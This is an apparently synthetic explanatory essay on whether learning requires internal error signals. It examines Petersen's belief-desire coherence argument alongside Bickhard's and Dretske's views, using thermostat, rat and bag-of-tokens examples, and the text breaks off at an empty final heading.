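# Whether a learning system needs internal error signals that compare its representations with its goals

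## What an error signal is and what it would mean to need one

An error signal is a quantity that registers a difference between two states and changes a system in response to that difference. Heating controls and autopilots use such signals, neuroscientists look for them in brains, and the programs that train neural networks typically compute one at every step. Some philosophers and cognitive scientists hold that nothing can learn, or be motivated, unless something inside it registers the gap between how it takes things to be and how it wants them to be. Steve Petersen (2003), in his dissertation *Belief-Desire Coherence*, argued that learning of any kind requires an internal standard of correctness, and Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, applied the claim to artificial intelligence. Whether such claims are true depends largely on what is meant by "error", "need" and "inside",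 each of which has more than one use.

### The thermostat

A household thermostat is the usual small example. In old mechanical models, a metal coil bends as the room warms or cools, a dial sets the temperature the owner wants, and a switch starts the heater when the coil's reading drops below that setting. The device compares a reading with a setting and acts on the difference. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), an early essay on control in machines and animals, described such behaviour as governed by negative feedback. It used "error" to mean the difference between an object's state at a given time and the final state that an observer interprets as its purpose.

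A thermostat does not learn, because after ten winters it still responds to a cold room exactly as it did on the first night. Petersen distinguishes mechanisms that adjust a creature's behaviour from those that adjust its dispositions, meaning what it would do in given circumstances. A sunflower turns with the sun all day, but its disposition to do so doesn't change. A mouse that gets through a maze faster on each attempt has acquired new dispositions.

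A small addition would turn the thermostat into a learner. Suppose the room always overshoots the setting by two degrees, because the radiators stay hot after the heater stops. A thermostat that recorded the overshoot and cut the heater off a little earlier the next time would improve with use. It would have two error signals, one that operates the switch and one that adjusts how the switch operates in future. Only the second is involved in learning. The ordinary thermostat has only the first, which shows that a system can have an error signal without learning. The disputed question is whether anything could learn with no error signal at all.

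Writers on agency disagree about the status of an ordinary thermostat. Petersen accepts it as a very primitive creature because it has a function and carries it out by itself. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) denies that it is an agent because it only compares the temperature with the setpoint, and *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) contrasts it with animals and learning systems because it merely reacts. *A Matter of Time* (2026) warns that if a preferred state that some observer can identify were enough for agency, a flame and a hurricane would be candidates too. This dispute is about the word "agent", and its outcome doesn't affect the point about learning.

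### Representations, goals and rewards

A representation here is a state inside a system that stands for something and can misrepresent it. Petersen imagines someone holding a lighter under a thermostat's coil. The coil indicates a hot room even though the room is cold, and the coil and switch are still working together as their designer intended. An internal error signal therefore compares a goal with the system's representation of the world, which may be false.

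When a representation doesn't match the world, which of the two should change depends on the kind of representation. Millikan (1995) illustrates this with a shopping list. If a shopper uses the list to decide what to buy, a mismatch means the wrong things are in the bag, but if the shopper later uses the same list as an inventory of the bag, a mismatch means the list is wrong. Philosophers call this difference the direction of fit. Beliefs have a mind-to-world direction because they are supposed to conform to the facts. Desires have a world-to-mind direction because they function to make the world conform to them, according to PhilPapers' summary of work on desire and motivation. "Cognition" will mean any belief-like state, however simple, and "conation" any desire-like one. Goals are conations. *A goal-centric outlook on learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) defines goals as representations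 of future states that an agent is motivated to realize.

The division is less clean than the list suggests. Millikan proposes that some representations both describe the world and direct action. The honeybee's dance, an example of hers that Petersen takes up, indicates where the nectar is and also sends the other bees there. An error signal needs two things to compare, and an animal that had only representations of this kind might have no separate goal to compare with its representation of the world. Petersen allows that the boundary is also blurred in more complex systems. For example, "gather the purple berries" is a directive to the muscles, but relative to the goal of staying fed, it is a hypothesis about how to achieve that goal.

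Two other positions would change what there is to compare. Ward (2026) argues that a state counts as a directive representation only if it makes a specific causal contribution to an outcome that isn't tied to any particular behaviour, and concludes that we should attribute such states much more sparingly. A dial that can only throw one switch looks like a poor candidate. *Pleasure and Desire*, a post on the philosophy of mind site the Brains Blog, rejects the world-to-mind account and holds that desires have correctness conditions, as beliefs do, because they represent how good or bad the options are for the creature. The most widely held theory of desire, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats a desire as a disposition to act, so that to want tea is to be disposed to get some. That theory doesn't include a comparison, so anyone who thinks motivation needs an error signal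 has to argue for that separately.

A reward is a number that scores outcomes and that a learning rule uses to strengthen or weaken behaviour. It is not an error signal by itself, because a score of 3 doesn't indicate a difference until something compares it with another number. Learning is a lasting change in a system's dispositions that improves its performance at something. This definition deliberately leaves open what causes the improvement. Petersen's conception of learning includes feedback towards an aim, so adopting it at the start would settle this report's question by definition.

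### Three signals in one event

Discussions of "error" in learning often treat three quantities as one, though they can have different values at the same moment. Suppose a rat expects 2 food pellets in the left-hand corner of its cage, wants 5, and finds 3 there, and that each pellet counts as one unit of reward.

The reward prediction error is the difference between the reward the rat received and the reward it expected, which is 3 − 2 = +1. The goal mismatch is the difference between the rat's representation of its situation and its goal, which is a shortfall of 2 pellets. The sensory prediction error about place is the difference between where the rat expected to sense the food and where it sensed it, which is 0. A learning rule that used the reward prediction error would strengthen whatever the rat had just done. The goal mismatch might lead the rat to look for more food, but it would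 not by itself show whether the rat's last move had been a good one.

The first row of the table repeats this event. Each later row changes one detail, which changes one signal but not the other two.

| What happens | Reward prediction error | Goal mismatch | Sensory prediction error about place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects 2, wants 5, finds 3 in the expected corner | +1 | 2 short | 0 |
| Has come to expect 3, wants 5, finds 3 in the expected corner | 0 | 2 short | 0 |
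| Expects 2, wants 5, finds 3 in the opposite corner | +1 | 2 short | the distance between the corners |
| Expects 2, wants only 3, finds 3 in the expected corner | +1 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the rat predicts its meals perfectly but stays hungry. It would still have an error to correct if its learning were driven by goal mismatch, but not if it were driven only by prediction errors.

A sensory prediction error also has to be about some feature. The original rat was right about the place but off by one on the number of pellets. That error of one matches the reward prediction error only because each pellet is worth one unit. A rat that had just eaten its fill would find the extra pellet equally unexpected but much less valuable. Molinaro and Collins cite evidence that satiety dampens the neural response to food.

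One error signal can also be used to compute another. In the homeostatic version of reinforcement learning (learning from reward) that Molinaro and Collins describe, the reward from food is the amount by which it reduces the gap between the body's present state and its set point. The rat begins 5 pellets short and ends 2 short, so its reward is 3. It expected to end 3 short, for a reward of 2, so the reward prediction error is again +1. Here, though, the +1 comes from comparing the rat's state with a goal. A simpler system gives every pellet a reward of 1 and never uses the number 5. Someone who recorded only the +1 could not tell which system had produced it, so finding a reward prediction error does not by itself show that it was computed from a represented goal.

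### Four senses of "need"

In 1943, Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote that all purposeful behaviour "may be considered to require negative feed-back", but then described a frog striking at a fly so fast that no signal from the eye could correct the movement once it had begun. They classed such cases as purposeful behaviour without feedback. Their weaker statement still holds, that some signal from the goal has to direct the behaviour at some time. A glimpse of the fly before the strike would satisfy it without any ongoing measure of error. They were writing about action, but claims about what learning needs shift between stronger and weaker meanings in the same way unless one says which of four meanings of "need" is intended.

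The claim that a learning system needs internal error signals may mean that correction against an internal standard is part of the meaning of "learning", as being unmarried is part of the meaning of "bachelor". The evidence for or against this is conceptual, and consists of real or invented cases that we would firmly call learning although they contain no such standard, or improvements that we would refuse to call learning because the standard is missing. Experiments cannot do much to settle the question, because if a rat got better at a maze with no internal error signal, a defender could always reply that the rat had not, strictly, learned.

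A mathematical claim of need would be that, for some stated class of tasks, every rule that reliably improves performance has to compute an error. This would require a proof, and a single rule that reliably improves performance without computing an error would refute it. A successful rule that does contain an error term, such as temporal-difference learning, which corrects each prediction using the next one, shows only that errors are sufficient in that case. It can also be unclear what counts as computing an error. Suppose a system has seen three values with an average of 3, and then sees a 7. It can take the difference between the new value and the old average, which is 4, and add a quarter of that difference to the old average to get 4. Or it can keep a running total and a count, now 16 and 4, and divide. The two methods always give the same answer, but only the first computes the difference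 between the old estimate and the new value. Anyone making the claim therefore has to specify whether it concerns a rule's input and output or the steps in between.

Perhaps a system could improve without an error signal, by trying random variations and keeping the ones that last, as natural selection does with genomes, but far more slowly than a system with one. Someone learning to throw darts does better on hearing "ten centimetres too far left" than on hearing "missed". Researchers can measure this advantage by running learners with and without the signal on the same task and counting the trials, data or computation each one uses. A large advantage on one task may shrink on another, and even a large advantage doesn't show that the signal is strictly required.

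Finally, animals may use error signals when they learn. Recordings can show that some quantity in the brain rises and falls as a given error would. To show that learning depends on this signal, an experimenter has to suppress it or add a false one and see whether learning changes accordingly. Even if it does, the experiment would not show whether animals evolved to use error signals because nothing else works or because these signals are fast and require few resources.

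### Where the system ends

The claim also requires the error signal to be internal, but it can be hard to say what it must be internal to, especially in artificial systems. A program that trains a neural network typically gives the network an example, compares the output with a target, and computes a number called the loss, which measures how far apart they are. It then adjusts the network's weights, the strengths of its connections, to reduce the loss. The loss is computed outside the network but within the training process. After training, engineers can use the network without computing a loss.

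Whether the network had an internal error signal therefore depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any judgement about whether a system is an agent likewise presupposes a choice of boundary, as well as choices about what counts as a goal and as adaptation. Their example is again the thermostat, whose boundary one can draw in several ways. They argue philosophically, without a formal proof, and say it remains unclear which principles for making these choices are defensible.

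Reinforcement learning researchers commonly count the reward as part of the environment, even when the learner's own body computes it, because the reward defines the task and the learner must not be able to alter it at will. The circuits that make food rewarding to a rat would then be inside the animal but outside the "agent". *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (2023) allows either the reward function to be inside the agent or the reward to arrive with each observation. *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014) points out that in a program written as one long series of instructions, it may not be clear which lines are the agent.

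The question isn't necessarily empty. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) found that where the boundary between agent and environment is drawn makes no difference to what many existing algorithms do, although it can change whether the assumptions in a mathematical analysis hold. Likewise, the program computes the loss, and the weights change because of it, wherever anyone draws the boundary.

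The line around the learner has to stay in the same place throughout the argument. Petersen writes that the chess program AlphaZero learned, by playing against itself, to value its queen above its knights. For his condition to hold there, the learner has to include the machinery that scored the games and adjusted the network. If the network alone did the learning, the case is a counterexample to the strict claim, since the network improved and the scoring took place outside it. Petersen would resist that description. He denies that a plant learns when natural selection improves its lineage, because the feedback reaches the lineage and no single plant gets better at anything. But a plant lineage improves by replacing its members, whereas the same network persists through every adjustment of its weights and performs better at the end. One can therefore accept that some comparison has to occur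 somewhere in the process that produces an improvement, and still doubt that it has to occur inside the thing that improves.

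## The argument that nothing can learn without an internal measure of error

Petersen came to learning by way of intelligence. He thinks people rank creatures, a class in which he includes thermostats, as more or less intelligent according to how well they keep achieving their aims when circumstances change. Learning is an especially powerful way of doing that. His argument about what learning requires, put together from the 2003 dissertation and the shorter version of 2020, has four steps:

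1. Arbitrary changes to a system are not learning, even when the system works better afterwards.
2. Learning is therefore purposeful: some part of the system adjusts other parts in response to feedback.
3. To guide those adjustments, the feedback has to measure how far the system is from where it should be, and it has to do so inside the learner.
4. A measure of this kind implicitly represents both the system's current state and the goal state that it falls short of.

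If all four hold, anything that learns has at least a crude cognition about how it is doing and a crude conation about how it should be doing.

### The mouse and the cheese

Petersen's example of arbitrary change is an imagined case in which cosmic rays or a dull hammer rearrange his brain. He might think better afterwards, but that would be luck. A mouse in a maze is different because how well it does on one attempt affects what it does on the next. It becomes less likely to repeat turns that leave it far from the food and more likely to repeat turns that bring it closer. If a mouse received neither food nor shocks and still settled on exactly the route the experimenters had in mind, they would put it down to accident.

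Petersen uses a second mouse to argue against the view that the cheese is the feedback and nothing inside the mouse has to measure anything. This mouse runs the same maze for the same cheese but never gets any faster. Both mice receive identical feedback from their surroundings, so whatever makes the first one learn must be inside it. Like the second mouse, the sunflower follows the sun all day without getting any better at it.

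The mouse starts out wanting food, and running the maze becomes a goal only later, as a way of getting it. The mouse can't check whether it has really eaten, and it reinforces whatever led to apparent food. Petersen expects that if, each time the mouse reached the target spot, an experimenter stimulated the brain centres that register a meal, its behaviour would change just as it does with cheese.

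He also has a more general reason for putting the measure inside. Suppose two people have exactly the same thoughts and experiences, but a demon is deceiving one of them, so that one has mostly false beliefs and the other mostly true ones. The deceived person has no internal sign of the mistakes to use in correcting them. An internal difference alone wouldn't be enough, because a measure of error has to vary with success and also push the system towards more of it. If the deceived person's visual field had a small patch of a different colour, for example, the patch wouldn't be a measure of error unless it changed how that person went on thinking.

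Petersen illustrates this with ECHO, a program by the philosopher Paul Thagard that works out which hypotheses best explain a set of data. ECHO has preset parameters that set, for example, how heavily it penalises complicated explanations and how far it tolerates contradictions. Thagard suggested that an extended version might learn better settings, and Petersen asks what "better" could mean. The programmers could tune the settings until ECHO's conclusions matched their own, but then they would be supplying the standard. For ECHO to improve by itself, a further mechanism would have to read its output, compare it with some optimal state and adjust the parameters.

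The example of the two mice doesn't quite establish the third step. It shows that something inside the learner has to respond to feedback, but not that something inside has to measure the error. If a surgeon watched a mouse in the maze and, after each wrong turn, weakened the connections that produced it, the mouse would get faster and the changes would not be arbitrary, but the surgeon would be measuring the error. Petersen writes that when early humans chipped a rock into a knife, they in effect gave its shape feedback, encouraging some shapes and discouraging others. The surgeon's work could be described the same way: the surgeon designed a better mouse, as the toolmaker designed a better rock, and the mouse learned nothing. This is consistent, but it makes the third step depend on where one draws the learner's boundary.

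The argument implies that some goals cannot be learned. For Petersen, a creature that learns to run the maze gains a new way of getting food, and in general a creature learns one thing to serve an aim it already has. The chain of aims has to end in basic ones that evolution or an engineer built in. Petersen later posed this as a puzzle about machines. If a system adjusted its supposedly final goal according to some measure of success, that measure would be its real final goal. He tried to soften this by suggesting that coherence among many simple goals could make a vague goal more precise, but the puzzle follows directly from the claim that all learning is correction against a standard.

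### Six brains in vats

Petersen argues that if learning requires an internal standard, that standard must concern the learner's aims, not just truth or accurate prediction. To make this case, he imagines three pairs of brains that aliens keep in vats and supply with simulated experience.

Aliens have put Amanda and Bill in vats, where they receive experiences much like those they would have had if left alone. Amanda thinks carefully, while Bill believes whatever he would like to be true. Because both are in vats, Bill has no fewer true beliefs than Amanda. Most people would still call Amanda the better thinker, so they must be judging by something other than the number of true beliefs.

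The aliens who hold Carl and Denise are kinder and make every wish appear to come true. When Carl hopes there is a ferris wheel behind him, he turns round and sees one. After enough experiences like this, he stops turning round to check, but Denise always waits for the experience. Petersen thinks Carl is smarter because he has adapted to the world he seems to live in, whereas Denise wastes time checking a bank balance that is always what she wants it to be. Carl also believes in undetectable pixies because he would like there to be some, and Petersen counts this in his favour too. Many readers will hesitate to agree, since no experience of Carl's could have confirmed the pixies. Petersen replies that if the same experiences occurred in a world where wanting something really did make it so, as a law of nature, Carl would have learned the law and Denise would have missed it.

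A rival explanation of these verdicts is that Amanda and Carl predict their experiences better than Bill and Denise do. Bill predicts his favourite curry for dinner and often gets pasta, and Denise fails to predict the ferris wheel. If learning is getting better at prediction, a learner could have an internal standard without wanting anything. Petersen invented Erin and Fred to rule out this explanation.

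The alien watches Fred and Erin for predictions and arranges for experience to contradict each one. Fred goes on predicting and is wrong every time. Erin's ability to predict has withered, and she now "predicts" only things she doesn't want. Petersen judges Fred the less intelligent. Suppose a monitor in Erin's brain emits a 1 when a prediction matches experience and a 0 when it doesn't. Whatever uses that signal could strengthen the predictor on 1s and weaken it on 0s, or do the reverse, and the signal doesn't determine which. If Erin "predicts" a toothache and none comes, the monitor emits a 0, even though she got what she wanted. Outside the vat, accurate predictions help people find food and avoid pain, so it helps a brain to strengthen a predictor that gets things right. According to Petersen, then, the direction of the adjustment depends on the creature's ends and isn't determined by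 whether predictions match experience.

The example shows that a comparison needs something else to turn it into an instruction, but it is less clear that this has to be an aim. Evolution could have wired a brain to strengthen its predictor on 1s without also giving it an aim. Like Fred's, such a brain would do very badly in the vat and quite well everywhere else. Petersen could say that accurate prediction is then one of the brain's basic aims, but that preserves his conclusion only by letting "aim" mean whichever direction the wiring pushes the brain.

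Petersen also argues that a learner that started with no preferences among things to learn about would have to consider an immense number of categories, such as "stimulation type 39 of optic nerve 781", and would have no reason to investigate one before another. It must therefore have some built-in interests. This seems right, although an interest needn't be a desire. An infant that looks longest at moving things learns more about them, but this doesn't show that the infant wants anything to move.

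All six brains have some kind of internal standard, but some standards suit the brain's world better than others. The cases can therefore help show what a learner's standard should be about, but they can't show that a learner needs one.

### Error that the system itself can detect

Mark Bickhard reached a similar conclusion in *Interaction and Representation* by starting from representation. Philosophers generally agree that a theory of representation has to explain how a representation can be false. If a frog snaps at a pebble, for example, an observer who knew the evolutionary history of the frog's fly-detecting cells could say that it had made a mistake. But the frog can't consult its evolutionary history. Bickhard therefore requires that the system at least sometimes be able to detect the error itself. Otherwise, he argues, error could never guide its behavior or learning, and any "learning"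 would be "pre-formed or pre-designed". Since animals do learn from error, he considers theories that leave no room for such detection refuted.

According to an old sceptical argument, nobody can detect errors in their own representations, because they would have to step outside themselves and compare the representation with the world. Bickhard answers by making the comparison entirely internal. When light from a fly reaches a frog's eye, the frog's nervous system sets up an indication that it can flick its tongue and that doing so will lead to a certain internal state. If the frog flicks its tongue and doesn't enter that state, the indication was false, and because the failure is internal to the frog, it can affect what the frog does next. On this account, the frog represents an opportunity to flick its tongue and eat, and doesn't need to represent flies.

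Bickhard and Petersen agree that the error has to register inside the learner, but they mean different errors. Bickhard means a failed anticipation, which is closer to a sensory prediction error than to a goal mismatch. Erin's case is a problem for this view, because the learner can't tell from a failed anticipation alone whether to do the same thing again. *The Interactivist Model* offers some help by tying success to survival, so that an activity succeeds when it contributes to keeping the organism alive. But the organism often can't detect that contribution. A frog that swallows a poisonous insect may enter exactly the internal state it anticipated and later die from the poison. What makes the act a failure is then different from what the frog can register as a failure, which is the problem Bickhard set out to avoid.

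Bickhard also limits his claim about learning to representations, which he writes can't, in the general case, be learned without detectable error. He accepts that engineers can train neural networks to sort inputs into classes, but denies that the sorting amounts to representation for the network itself. His claim therefore allows for systems that improve at a task without detecting any error of their own.

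Fred Dretske, in his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*, connected learning with misrepresentation in the opposite direction, arguing that learning makes misrepresentation possible. Suppose a light comes on whenever a lever will deliver food. At first, the light causes a state in a rat's brain that has no influence on what the rat does. After conditioning, that state causes the rat to press the lever. As Stephen Stich summarises the theory, the state now causes the behaviour because it indicates that the lever is live, so indicating this has become its function, which makes it a belief or at least a "proto-belief". The state can then fail to perform its function. If the light comes on when the lever is dead, the rat's brain misrepresents the lever as live.

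In an earlier paper, which Petersen cites, Dretske explained why learning matters to whether an internal state can be wrong. If a frog has a fixed set of ways to detect flies, one can always say that its internal state means "the first pattern or the second or the third", and then the state is never wrong. If the frog can keep learning new ways to detect flies, there is no fixed list of patterns for the state to mean, so it is better read as meaning "fly".

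Dretske's theory fits awkwardly with the claim that learning requires representation. On his account, the rat's brain state represents nothing during learning and becomes a representation as a result. The conditioning must then be driven by something else, presumably the machinery that makes food rewarding, which may or may not represent anything. Petersen's view can accommodate this, because he writes that the ability to learn partly constitutes having a goal. On that reading, a represented goal would be part of what we attribute to a creature when we say it learns, rather than a prior condition of its learning.

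Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, argues that Dretske's appeal to learning doesn't secure the possibility of misrepresentation. *Indication and adaptation* (1992) concludes that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with biological function fails, though in a way that points towards a better theory. Bickhard objects that the rat has no access to the correlation between its brain state and the lever, so the correlation can't cause the rat to press. That objection seems too strong, because the correlation can affect the rat without the rat measuring it. Each time the light is on and the lever is live, pressing brings a reward, which strengthens the connection between the brain state and pressing.

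*Why Learning Requires Feeling* (Berg, 2026), a paper for an AAAI symposium, is the most recent and boldest version of the necessity claim. It argues that any system that learns must have goals, choose actions, evaluate the outcomes against its goals and update its behaviour. The evaluation must have a direction, because a loss of 0.3 alone doesn't determine which way to move a network's weights. Berg then identifies this signed evaluation with valence, the felt goodness or badness of an experience, on the grounds that the two have the same structure and causal role, much as physicists identified heat with molecular motion. On this view, a thermostat feels nothing because it evaluates but doesn't learn.

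The point about direction resembles the lesson of Erin's monitor, but Berg treats several different signals as one. One of the evaluations in the paper is the temporal-difference error, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), where r is the reward received, V(s) and V(s′) are the rewards the agent predicted from its previous and its new situation, and γ discounts the future. Berg also describes an agent that expects a large penalty and receives it. Berg writes that the agent isn't surprised, but its state is negative because something is thwarting its goal. If the penalty is 10 and nothing follows it, δ = −10 + 0 − (−10) = 0, so temporal-difference learning would change nothing. The goal mismatch is bad for this agent, but the agent would learn from a reward prediction error, so the two can hardly be the same property.

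The other signal is the gradient, whose sign indicates whether raising a particular weight would raise or lower the loss. After a single mistake, the gradient is positive for some weights and negative for others, so its sign doesn't show whether the outcome was good or bad either. A learner can also improve without a gradient by changing a weight slightly, then keeping the change if the loss falls from 0.3 to 0.25 or undoing it if the loss rises to 0.35. This is roughly the idea behind evolution strategies.

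### Learning by definition

The easiest objection to Petersen is that his definition of "learning" assumes his conclusion. He doesn't count natural selection as learning, yet he describes it as feedback towards a goal that is only implicit in the feedback. So by his own account, there can be feedback and steady improvement without anything that measures error. Natural selection doesn't qualify as learning because it improves a lineage instead of an individual.

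To test how much depends on this, suppose the selection happens inside a single animal. The animal has a dozen ways of foraging, each run by its own circuit, and each circuit lives on the sugar its own foraging brings in. Over a summer the unproductive circuits waste away, and by autumn the animal forages much better than it did in spring. Its own performance has changed its dispositions, yet no part of it compares its sugar intake with a target. Bickhard, in *Learning is Scaffolded Construction*, similarly describes learning as a process that tries out constructions and removes or modifies those that fail. But his organism can detect the failure, whereas the imaginary animal's unproductive circuits starve without the animal detecting anything. If Petersen says that the animal hasn't learned, his conclusion depends on his definition of learning. If he says that a circuit's need for sugar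 is its standard of correctness, he must also accept that every plant has such standards, since plants need sugar too.

Real examples also fall between the hammer blow and the error signal. A snail withdraws less and less when it is touched repeatedly without harm. Textbooks usually call this habituation and count it as a simple form of learning, although in some cases the response may fade only because a connection between nerve cells weakens with use. A newly hatched gosling learns which moving object to follow by being near one at the right age. A system that estimates an average from a running total and a count gets more accurate without ever computing how far off it was. None of these changes is arbitrary, and none obviously depends on a measure of error, so showing that a change is not arbitrary is not enough to show that feedback guided it.

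Petersen's best reply is that habituation and imprinting are, in Bickhard's word, "pre-formed". Habituation helps the snail only because repeated light touches have usually been harmless in the history of its species. If the same touch began to injure the snail, a connection that weakened with use would keep weakening. Likewise, a gosling that has imprinted on a farmer's boots will keep following them. Evolution shaped these responses in advance, and it can't prepare an animal for everything. On this view, a system can adapt to circumstances it wasn't designed for only if it gets feedback on how it is doing. This claim is better than the original because it explains why the kind of learning Petersen describes matters, and because a system that adapted to such circumstances without feedback would refute it.

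It is also a weaker claim, because feedback on how a system is doing need not measure how far the system is from a goal. The foraging animal would cope with a fruit that none of its ancestors had met, since any circuit that found the fruit would thrive. The sugar is feedback, but nothing in the animal registers how much sugar it should have.

### Implicit goals

Petersen never claims that a mouse's brain contains an explicit target. The goal and the current state are only implicit in the mechanism, so a critic can reasonably ask what the word "represents" adds to a description of how the mechanism works. A marble in a bowl rolls back towards the bottom whenever someone pushes it away. One could call its distance from the bottom an error and the bottom a goal, but nobody supposes that the marble represents the bottom.

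One good answer is that the mouse can be wrong, whereas the marble's position can't be mistaken about anything. If an experimenter stimulates the brain centre that registers a meal, the mouse enters the state that normally goes with having eaten, so it reinforces a useless turn. This supports the claim that the mouse has a cognition. It gives less support to the claim that it has a conation, since a goal can be unfulfilled but not false. A more useful test for goals is whether changing a single part of the system could make the rest pursue something new. Turning a thermostat's dial changes the temperature it aims for without altering the coil or the switch. To make the marble settle somewhere else, one has to reshape the bowl, which is also what moves the marble.

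Petersen himself draws on Millikan's historical account of function, in which an effect is something's function if the thing exists because it or its ancestors achieved that effect. A mouse's circuits are for getting food because earlier mice with such circuits ate. Bickhard objects to all such theories that the past can affect an organism now only through its present state. This objection is awkward for Petersen, who insists that error must be accessible from within. He can answer that the mouse needs access only to the signal and doesn't need to know why it counts as being about food, just as a pilot can use an altimeter without knowing who calibrated it.

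Petersen can also accept some vagueness about what a state represents. He is sympathetic to Daniel Dennett's view that there may be no exact fact about whether a frog's brain state means "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing", and that the options narrow as the animal acquires more ways of sensing and responding. The same could be true of goals. But then the claim that every learner represents a goal comes close to the claim that it is useful to describe every learner as having one, and a neuroscientist might find no brain state that corresponds to the goal.

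Bickhard's own model also supports the critic. In his example of the frog, the anticipated outcome is one of the frog's internal states, and the frog picks it out with what he calls a pointer, as a program might store the address of a subroutine. The frog makes an error when it doesn't arrive at that state. Bickhard says explicitly that this mechanism involves no representation of the outcome, and he introduces it so that he can explain representation without presupposing it. If he is right, a system can detect its own errors without representing what it was aiming at, so the fourth step of Petersen's argument doesn't follow from the third.

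### A bag of tokens

The simplest learners that use rewards are the hardest to reconcile with the idea that learning requires a represented goal. Suppose a mouse reaches a fork where the food is always on the left. It chooses a direction by drawing a token from a bag that starts with one marked "left" and one marked "right", then puts the token back and takes that turn. If it finds food, it adds another token of the same kind. Otherwise, it leaves the bag unchanged. After one rewarded turn the chance of going left is 2 in 3, and after eight it is 9 in 10. The mouse gets steadily better at finding food, but it stores no expected reward or desired amount of food, and it never subtracts one number from another.

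Petersen's discussion of Erin's monitor suggests he would say that this mouse's food detector indicates how things are, and that the bag shows what the mouse is after by gaining a token after each success, when it could have gained one after each failure. This is a fair description, but it locates the goal in how the system reacts to the signal. If an engineer relabeled the signal so that 0 meant food and 1 meant no food, and reversed the rule for adding tokens, the mouse would behave exactly as before, so the number itself has no more to do with success than with failure.

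Even if the reaction amounts to a goal, its content is unclear. Petersen raises this problem about a machine that its designers reward whenever its camera shows large piles of paperclips. The machine's goal might be to make paperclips or only to have images of them in its visual stream, and a single source of reward doesn't determine which. Petersen suggests adding further rewards, such as the feel of wire going in and the tinkling of clips landing on the pile, because the simplest way to obtain all of them together is to make real paperclips. That makes it more plausible that a machine with many senses has the intended goal. It doesn't help with the bag of tokens, which has a single detector and would respond the same way to cheese, a convincing smell of cheese or an electrode.

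The bag does meet a weaker requirement, which is that good and bad outcomes affect the learner differently and that the difference lasts. Learning from the results of one's own actions may well require something like this, but it is much less than measuring the distance to a goal. Without an error measure, the mouse adapts more slowly. If the food moves to the right-hand side after those eight successes, left turns that find no food leave the bag unchanged, and it takes about 32 further trials on average before the two turns are equally likely. A mouse that compared each outcome with what it had come to expect could start to weaken its tendency to turn left on the first trial without food.

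## Agreement between beliefs and desires as the learning signal

Petersen argued that a learner needs an internal measure of how it is doing, and suggested that this measure is how well its beliefs match its desires. For example, if a cat wants to be fed but believes that it hasn't been, the mismatch is an error for its brain to reduce. The proposal is worth examining even for someone who rejects the argument that learning requires such a measure, since a signal can help a learner without being necessary.

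### Two short cuts

A creature can't compare its desires with the world directly, so it can measure only apparent satisfaction, which counts a desire as satisfied when the creature believes it is. An obvious objection is that a creature could achieve this through wishful thinking. Petersen says he would like to be a pirate, and the quickest way to bring his beliefs into line with that desire is to believe he is one. He admits that a creature that always thought this way would score very well until it died of thirst within a few days. Its early death wouldn't lower its score, because it would believe it was living a long life.

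The opposite shortcut, which Petersen calls thinkful wishing, changes the desire instead. Someone who believes that a nuclear war is about to start could begin to want one. A milder case is the fox in Aesop, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour.

The philosopher Dion Scott-Kakures, whose account Petersen considers at length, points out that some mistakes do more harm than others. A man dying of thirst should accept a drink on slight evidence that it is safe, while a queen with treacherous courtiers should demand more. If disappointment counts as a harm too, then wanting something to be true lowers the amount of evidence one should ask for. Petersen thinks this justifies at most a slight bias towards what one wants to believe, because a test so lax that the favoured answer always passes isn't reasonable.

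His own answer is that when a belief clashes with a desire, other thoughts usually indicate which should change. Someone who wants grapes and believes they have none also believes that shops sell grapes and that they have money, so they can change the belief by buying some. In the pirate's case, beliefs about what century it is count against the desire. Someone starving on an island with no food should keep both the belief and the desire, and stay dissatisfied. A good measure therefore has to take many thoughts into account at once and sometimes favour leaving a mismatch in place.

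### Scoring a set of thoughts

Petersen found the mathematics for this in ECHO, Thagard's program for judging hypotheses, and in a later program called DECO. ECHO takes in statements such as "hypothesis 1 explains observation 1" and "hypothesis 1 contradicts hypothesis 2". It turns each explanation into a positive link between two propositions and each contradiction into a negative link. It then accepts some propositions and rejects others to satisfy as many links as possible, giving more weight to stronger links. DECO, which Thagard developed with the philosopher Elijah Millgram, does the same for decisions. It links goals, subgoals and actions positively if they help to bring each other about and negatively if they are hard to combine. Accepting one of these elements means adopting it as part of a plan. Since support runs both ways along a link, DECO can revise ends as well as means. For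 example, someone who wants to run every day might therefore adopt the goal of running a marathon.

Petersen saw other gaps besides ECHO's inability to improve its own settings. DECO could settle on plans that support one another well but bring the agent less of what it wants than a less coherent set would. Both programs also take their links as given. Thagard and Millgram acknowledged that whether one action helps another depends on the facts, but DECO doesn't work out how its links should change when factual beliefs change. Petersen proposed a single network of beliefs and desires that adjusts its links according to how well the beliefs and desires end up matching.

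In his model, each thought x has an acceptance value a(x) between −1, for complete rejection, and 1, for complete acceptance. Each pair of thoughts has a constraint c(x,y), also between −1 and 1, which is positive if the two belong together and negative if they conflict. The coherence of the whole set is

H = Σ c(x,y) a(x) a(y),

added up over the pairs. A positive constraint raises the total if the creature accepts both thoughts or rejects both. A negative constraint raises it if the creature accepts one and rejects the other.

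Some constraints never change. The belief that something is so and the desire that it be so always have a constraint of +1 between them. Petersen also adds a special element that the creature always accepts, and ties the creature's defaults to it. The defaults are basic reports from the senses on the cognitive side and broad aims, such as getting food or avoiding pain, on the conative side. The creature can still reject a default if enough other thoughts conflict with it. The remaining constraints, such as the one between a hypothesis and a piece of evidence, can change within limits set by the creature's design. The creature therefore has to find the acceptance values that give the highest total under its present constraints, and it has to adjust the changeable constraints so that higher totals become possible. Petersen counts only the second as learning.

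Finding the best acceptance values is difficult. In his later paper, Petersen compares it to planning the tables at a wedding, where each pair of guests gets on more or less well and moving one guest affects several others. Just twenty thoughts to accept or reject give more than a million combinations. Karsten Verbeurgt, a collaborator of Thagard's, showed that the general problem is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method that solves every case exactly. But artificial neural networks can find good approximate solutions by repeatedly updating each unit according to the weighted activity of its neighbours. Petersen took this to suggest that a brain could do something similar.

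### The empty bowl

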